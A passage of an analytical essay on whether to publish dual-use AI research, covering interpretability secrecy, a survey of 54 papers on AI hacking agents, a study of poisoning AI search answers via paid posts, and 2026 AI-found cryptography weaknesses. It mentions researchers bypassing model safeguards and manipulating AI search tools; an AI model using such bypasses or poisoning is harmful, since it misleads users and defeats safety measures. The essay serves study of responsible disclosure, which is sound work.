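A reader who disagreed replied that interpretability research was harmless only because it didn't yet work very well. He argued that researchers who understood a model well enough to rewrite it by hand could surely improve it too. He doubted that anyone could tell beforehand which insights would mostly help safety, and thought this might become clear only years after publication.

Soares took a position between these two in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He thought interpretability research was not yet close to dangerous insights and would grow faster in the open. But he thought researchers should keep their work private once they began to find significant ways to improve models. They could still share results with people at other laboratories who had promised not to use them to improve models. He also considered it much more urgent to keep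 research private if it aims directly at more capable AI.

His plan depends on researchers noticing the right moment to stop publishing and having a trusted network ready by then. One commenter suggested setting up confidentiality agreements and lists of trusted people straight away. Even then, if a busy field suddenly went quiet, competitors would infer that its researchers had found something.

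Tools for dealing with misusers work less well when the readers of most concern are expert, well-funded companies. Leaving out the code would hardly slow these companies down, and an engineer at a large AI company would pass the usual checks for controlled access. Soares's network instead asks members for a promise about how they will use what they learn, which is harder to verify.

Defenders can't repair this kind of harm either, because nobody can issue an update that slows AI progress back down. The same person may even produce both the benefit and the harm. A developer who looks inside a model to find out why it lies can use the same tool to find out why it is bad at arithmetic.

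The comparison is therefore between two amounts of time:

time gained = months by which safety work advances − months by which AI capabilities advance

If a finding brings safety work forward by three months and dangerous AI forward by one, safety researchers gain two months. Nobody can measure either number well, and one paper's effect on a whole industry is usually tiny. Researchers can have more influence when they choose a question. One commenter on the case study recommended studying a model's values and reporting only what bears on them, because such results would have little use outside safety. Another replied that broad research is more likely to solve problems nobody has thought of yet. Both may be right, in which case a researcher has to give up some unexpected discoveries to lower the risk.

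### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Large laboratories have given similar reasons for publishing less. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

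Both positions also suit a company that sells AI. Conjecture's policy treats a faster way to train models as dangerous information, which other companies would protect as a trade secret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could delay strategically important ones on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. A delay for safety reasons would affect researchers waiting for those papers in the same way.

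A company's safety reason for withholding a technique can be valid even if it also has a commercial motive. If the technique really is dangerous, withholding it gives the public some protection. The commercial motive becomes a problem when it keeps the company quiet after the danger has passed, or when the secret is that the company's own product is unsafe.

Outsiders can check a company's stated reason for withholding research against its other actions. If it withholds a training technique because it fears speeding up AI progress, but then uses the technique in its next model, it has slowed its rivals' progress but not its own. If it withholds a way to bypass safeguards because it fears misuse, it should be willing to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, including competitors, and to publish the fact that its own model failed a safety test, without revealing the method.

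Commercial pressure can also affect which questions safety researchers ask. In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one reader suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the rest of the company improve its models. Another expected the team to choose its own research, with the company influencing it mostly through hiring and culture. The first reader then softened the claim, describing the pressure as a wish to produce work that would excite one's colleagues. These comments were outside speculation, but this milder pressure is plausible in almost any workplace, and no publication policy would reveal it.

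### What 54 papers reported

Most researchers don't publish an internal policy, but their papers provide evidence of how they handle dual-use risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, covers 54 papers on agents that carry out cyberattacks. Anyone who obtains such an agent can aim it at a stranger's network. Happe and Cito counted how often the researchers recognised this risk and what they did about it.

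| What the researchers reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protected their own laboratory from the agent | 49 |
| Acknowledged that others could misuse it | 31 |
| Released the code | 21 |
| Printed attack prompts without releasing all the code | 6 |
| Withheld the code or limited access for safety | 4 |
| Gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers | 4 |
| Took at least one concrete countermeasure | 8 |

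Happe and Cito counted the papers that reported a concrete countermeasure, such as limiting access to the code, giving advice specific to AI attackers, or telling a company about a weakness. Seven of the 31 papers whose researchers acknowledged possible misuse reported one, compared with one of the other 23. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when they also counted general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, which raised the totals to 16 of the 31 papers and two of the 23.

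Researchers who acknowledged the risk of misuse weren't more likely to withhold their code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. Perhaps people who release a tool feel more need to defend the decision in writing, in which case an ethics section might be a sign that the dangerous material is available.

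Happe and Cito also tried the most generous interpretation they could. They assumed that every team that hadn't released its code had withheld it for safety, counted general advice, and treated laboratory precautions as a sign that researchers understood the danger. On that reading the gap was much smaller, but researchers still recognised the risk in 52 papers and did something about it in only 38.

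Almost all the teams protected their own systems during the experiment, for example by running the agent on an isolated network. This does not protect anyone whose network the agent might attack after publication.

The most obvious missed opportunity is reporting safeguard bypasses to the developers of the AI models inside the agents. In nine papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards to make it attack something, and none of those papers mentions telling the model's developer how. Contacting a developer was clearly possible, since researchers in three papers had done so to report dangerous abilities they observed. Reporting a bypass takes an email, and the developer may be able to fix the problem for every user.

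These figures cover only what researchers reported, and some may have done more. Happe classified the papers himself, discussed difficult cases with Cito, and used two AI models to check the results. Many of the agents also relied on well-known attacks. Only one paper reported a new software vulnerability, and its researchers disclosed it. General advice is a reasonable response to an old attack, because its victims are often people who never followed the advice.

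### What conferences require

Researchers often write about misuse because a conference asks them to. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences. The rules differ a lot in detail, but all six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds.

Of the six conferences, USENIX Security requires the most. Researchers must include an ethics section, identify the people their work could affect, weigh the harms against the benefits, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the harms, or list the harms they did not address. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section in every paper. NDSS, another large conference, tells researchers to "proactively anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of doing and publishing their work. Two of the six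 offer only a sentence or two of guidance.

Machine-learning conferences have similar requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has researchers state on a checklist whether their paper discusses possible harms and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse.

Most of the 54 papers came out before the 2026 security rules, and few would have met the strictest of those rules. Twenty had a separate ethics section, and researchers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and explained their decision in only four.

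Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing a danger. Suppose a team tests an attacking agent on its own isolated computers, using old attacks. The project doesn't need an ethics review because it involves no human participants, and the team has nothing to disclose because the agent finds no new flaw. The team can write a careful discussion of misuse and still publish the code the next day.

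They would rather have conferences ask what concrete steps a team took to prevent misuse and what remaining harm it accepts. Their own checklist adds the question of how better AI models would change the answer, since an agent becomes more capable whenever someone puts a newer model into it. Researchers mentioned in only two of the 54 papers that this could make misuse worse. The checklist also asks researchers to report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer and to explain how defenders can protect themselves from the tool.

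### Two statements, line by line

Two recent papers show how researchers defend a decision to publish. Both teams thought about the problem and withheld something, so they did better than many of the 54.

Zhang and colleagues end their paper on novices and biology with a five-sentence impact statement. They first raise the attention hazard of publishing results that suggest a general AI model can replace the expertise untrained people once needed for dangerous experiments. They then appeal to "informed openness", arguing that concealment would make it harder to design rules, training and access controls. Finally, they note that they left out operational details and argue that early evidence will help the biosecurity community prepare safeguards before the ability becomes widespread.

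*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* studies how someone could get a false claim into the answers of AI search tools by posting it on ordinary websites. The paper gives three reasons for publishing measurements that manipulators could also use: companies already sell this service, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The researchers are withholding their templates and tools, but may release overall measurements and other harmless material after a review.

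The argument that the threat already exists has the best evidence. The AI search researchers found 13 companies advertising services of this kind and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts within half an hour, and an hour later one AI search tool was citing them and repeating the invented details. A single purchase shows that somebody can buy the service, but not how often it works. Zhang and colleagues rely on the argument less openly, though they could have made more of it, because their novices used models that were already on the market. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, but this is a rather weak measure because people may have had trouble without mentioning it.

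Their opening sentence slightly overstates their results. The trial covered work on a computer, and Hong and colleagues found much smaller effects in a laboratory, where dangerous experiments would have to take place.

Both teams offer less support for the claim that defenders gain more. The AI search researchers privately sent their findings to all ten search platforms they had studied, and six replied that they would take the findings into account. This is good evidence that defenders wanted the information. But the platforms already had it, so publishing the paper gives defenders a further benefit only if it helps somebody else, such as other researchers or the websites where people post. The defences the researchers suggest are also untested.

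The same measurements could help manipulators with small budgets. The researchers compared similar articles on websites that AI search tools often cite and on websites they rarely cite. In all five comparisons, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful rarely cited site appeared only after 20 posts. The researchers reply that manipulators can already buy this knowledge, but their survey recorded what companies advertise, and companies may claim to know more than they do.

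In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues mention governance, training and access controls but don't name any decision that the results would change. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that misleading answers may deter misusers better than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise and prompts people to try other sources. Developers might want to know this, but it also gives misusers a reason to distrust answers that come too easily. Zhang and colleagues don't consider that risk in their impact statement.

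The promise to leave out operational details is the easiest to hold researchers to, because anyone can check the paper for them. Readers can't as easily tell whether enough was left out. Neither statement mentions asking an outsider to try to reconstruct the missing details, and the AI search researchers don't say who will carry out their review.

Either team could have made a stronger case by naming a defender who needed the published figures rather than just a private briefing. The MLCommons researchers did something similar for their results on child sexual exploitation. Naming a defender takes more work than making a general appeal to openness, because the team has to ask defenders first.

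## Code-breaking results found by AI in 2026: what was published and what was withheld

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic had to decide several times whether to publish weaknesses in cryptography that it had found with its AI models. It published one attack in July and another in November, with the full mathematics. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and would not publish their methods. These decisions are easy to compare because they involved the same company, field and kind of tool.

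### Why cryptography is slow to replace

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to check who sent it. It protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Replacing it takes years, partly because the computers at both ends of a connection have to switch. Manufacturers also build some protections into equipment for its whole working life, according to Sabin's *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (2026).

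Governments had started replacing much of today's cryptography before any of these discoveries, because a large enough quantum computer could break it. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, relies on problems that should be hard even for such a computer. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

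Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a working attack exists. US officials say that adversaries are already copying messages for this purpose. An organisation that switches to new encryption in 2030 can't protect a message that somebody copied in 2027.

### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. It had survived two years of expert review but was not yet in use.

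In July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to restore its original security, and larger keys would have removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published the attack in full, with demonstration code, and announced it on NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, though the newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

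The case for publishing this attack was very strong. Nobody was using the scheme, so nobody could be harmed by an attack on it, and NIST holds these competitions so that people will find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. If Anthropic had told only the designers, other cryptographers might have repeated the mistake.

But Anthropic also published a good deal about how its researchers got the model to do this kind of work. For another result, on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, it released the researchers' prompts and the model's reasoning at the crucial step. It also helped create a public set of test problems for measuring how well models break ciphers. Someone targeting a cipher in current use could use all of this as a template. The prompts probably added little, since they were mostly instructions to keep looking for something new. It was more useful for a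 misuser to learn that the person supervising the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

Anthropic expected a harder case to follow, and wrote that it would be "prudent to consider how researchers should react" if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems.

### The lattice papers, 30 November

Two of the main US post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One described a new theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system.

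Anthropic had first shared the results with the US government and a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel discussed them at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break the US standards, because it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised people to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

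Publishing these papers was riskier than publishing the HAWK attack, because people already use the standards. About 70% of British internet traffic has post-quantum protection, for example. If people improve the attack, some of them may be hostile, and Anthropic will have given them a head start.

The papers also gave designers a warning that could be years early. Organisations are choosing cryptography that they may have to keep for decades, so they need to know about any doubts before they buy it. Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind used in the two standards. Cryptographers can instead use unstructured lattices, which the attack does not weaken.

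The review was also better timed than the one for the H5N1 papers, because the experts had assessed the work before the public saw it. This didn't prevent alarm, but people who looked for an independent opinion could find one quickly.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, announced jointly with two other US government offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices did not consider this "an immediate and widespread threat", and they named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the government's push the same day.

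Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid and concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed that the warning was about those papers, which had come out two days before it. Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. He said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

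Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

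Withholding the method hinders defenders less here than it often would, because a replacement already exists and an organisation can install it without knowing how the attack works. In the invented jailbreak example, by contrast, developers might have needed the exact prompts to repair their models.

The companies gave no date or condition for releasing the rest. They could, for instance, have promised to reconsider once the largest internet services had switched. Without such a commitment, the secrecy may outlast the danger, as it did with the botulinum toxin.

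### Comparing the three decisions

The table compares the three decisions on some of the factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication.

| | HAWK | Lattice attack | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes, and spreading | Yes |
| Is there a fix? | Choose another scheme | None needed yet, and unstructured lattices are an alternative | Move to the post-quantum standards |
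| Time to replace the system | None, because nobody had installed it | Years | Months for some companies, years for many others |
| Would others have found it? | Probably in time: experts had missed it, but a model took 60 hours | Unclear | Probably, since two companies found weaknesses separately |
| What became public | The full attack | The full attack | The existence of the weaknesses |

Anthropic's decisions are consistent if its rule is to publish a method only when defenders would have time to respond before anyone could use it. The lattice standards would take years to replace, but an attacker would also need a quantum computer that nobody is close to building. The December weaknesses concern cryptography that people rely on today.

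By contrast, the likelihood that others will find the same thing favors publication. Under the formula for added harm, publication does less harm when misusers would soon have had the information anyway, which seems more likely for the December weaknesses than for the other results. But the possible loss is so large that even a few months' delay could matter. A rival that found the weaknesses might also keep them secret, leaving criminals and less capable governments without them.

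### What two separate discoveries imply

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. The answer would help outsiders estimate what a third laboratory is likely to find.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had each found ten weaknesses (the real number is unknown). If five were on both lists, OpenAI's search probably catches about half of what there is to find. A third laboratory with an equally good model would then find about five of Anthropic's ten, so they would not stay secret for long.

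If only one weakness appeared on both lists, there would be roughly 100 to find. The third laboratory would probably find only one of Anthropic's ten, but about eight of its own discoveries would be new to both companies. The weaknesses Anthropic found would then stay secret longer, but withholding them would protect people less because a rival could exploit many others. In both cases, defenders are safer replacing the old cryptography than relying on secrecy.

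This calculation assumes that the third laboratory has an equally good model. Some estimates put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). That suggests a delay of months, though the estimate is of the models' general ability, and a rival might not look in the same place.

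A delay of a few months would be enough to protect some people. Anthropic and OpenAI could be well into their own switch to the new protection by then, and Whitehouse expects people who use reputable online services and automatic updates to receive it without doing anything. The delay would do little for a power station with equipment that nobody can update. Google recommends switching by 2029, and Britain wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

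### A warning that named no algorithm

The US and British governments told people to hurry but did not say what was weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up, but named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian understands that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet.

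Other people guessed at what had been withheld. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both of the main methods behind today's web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated a source's claim that one widely used method was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. No government or AI company has confirmed any of these accounts.

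It is hard to give defenders useful instructions without also giving attackers a clue, and the NSA's guidance may have made it easier to guess where the weakness was. It told operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve for its own sensitive systems, and at least one cryptographer used the list to infer where the weakness might be. The agency did not say that anyone had broken those methods, so the inference may be wrong.

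Vague warnings can also do harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Soghoian worries that organisations will cause failures by rushing a change that needs years of planning and testing. A hospital that can replace only half of its systems this year cannot work out from a vague warning which half to replace first.

Naming the algorithm would help that hospital, but it would also tell a hostile government where to concentrate its mathematicians and computers. The uplift could be large if the government had no idea where to look, and small if the rumours were correct and it had already read them. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know how hard the attack is to find once someone knows the target. As of 8 December 2026, the public also did not know:

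- when each company made its discovery;
- how much computing power an attack would take, or whether it would need a quantum computer;
- whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses before the companies found them.

If the NSA did know, it may have had a reason to stay quiet, since it could use such weaknesses to read foreign messages. Nobody has published evidence that it knew. Soghoian notes that the government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks. An agency that benefits from a weakness should not be the only one deciding when to disclose it.

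Outside checking would also help, because a mistake may go unnoticed for longer when fewer people can see the result. According to Anthropic's July announcement, the model took a week to find its attack on the weakened cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Proving a result without revealing it

A team led by Google had tried to solve this problem in March. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. That is nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate, but still far more than any existing machine has.

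The researchers thought it was time to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks, but that people still needed reliable estimates of the danger so that they would start switching to quantum-resistant cryptography in time. An estimate without evidence could do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. They therefore withheld the design of the attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

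For example, suppose a child has found a tiny figure hidden in a crowded drawing and wants to prove it without revealing where the figure is. The child covers the drawing with a much larger sheet of cardboard that has a small hole showing only the figure. A friend can then see that the child has found the figure, but not where it is on the page.

Google's version relied on a public program that tested whether a design for part of the attack worked and counted the operations it needed. The researchers ran the program on their secret design and published a proof that the program had produced the reported numbers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the design.

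Such a proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In April the security company Trail of Bits announced in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a proof of a better result than Google's, without having achieved that result. The forgery showed that the original program could accept a false claim, but it didn't show that Google's estimate was wrong.

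The withheld designs stayed secret for about two months. By June other people had reproduced and improved them, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, one of Google's researchers, describes the proof as a compromise and writes that the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year."

The announcement may have hastened the end of the secret, because everyone learned from it that a better design existed and how good it was. But in a discussion recorded in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Tiepelt and Ivezic, 2026), the cryptographer Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers "not so surprising" given earlier published work, so others might have reached them soon anyway. Two months was far too short for cryptocurrency users to change their systems, but they got a credible warning, which was the main purpose of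 publishing.

Anthropic and OpenAI could use a similar zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that the December weaknesses are real. But they would have to state exactly what they were proving, which would probably reveal which algorithm is weak. The proof would be more useful after the companies had decided to name the algorithm, because outsiders could then judge the danger without seeing the attack.

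### The reported request to pause

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

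Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. If this is right, the pause did not stop Anthropic from publishing the lattice papers on 30 November, perhaps because it had already finished the research.

The sources also said the NSA was considering rules under which researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any important finding first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

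The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. An attack that a laboratory hasn't developed can't be stolen from it, which is also the usual argument for stopping a risky study early. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to make these decisions.

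Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness in a system that people use. But she argues that slowing discovery itself would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but many cryptographers without one would make the same argument. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement, two days after the *New York Times* reported that they had paused such research.

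Soghoian expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed. Clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts whom American AI companies employ. One of the Reuters sources said that some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Export rules caused similar trouble in 2012, when the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier get a licence before publishing his bird flu paper.

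One source said that the pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese models really are 90 days behind, that is about two thirds of the American lead, although the lead in cryptography may differ from the lead in general ability.

The two sides disagree mainly about how a rival would get an attack. A pause keeps an attack from a rival that would have to steal it, but leaves defenders knowing less than they could if the rival can find one with its own models. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI make independent discovery more likely, but they don't show that a laboratory with weaker models could do the same.

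A narrower pause would address the risk of theft while stopping less of the useful research. The companies could stop turning known weaknesses into practical attacks, since defenders already have enough reason to replace the old cryptography. They could keep testing the post-quantum standards, because a serious flaw there would change what everyone should install. But a model good enough to test the new standards may also be good enough to attack the old ones, so the companies would still have to protect the model from theft.
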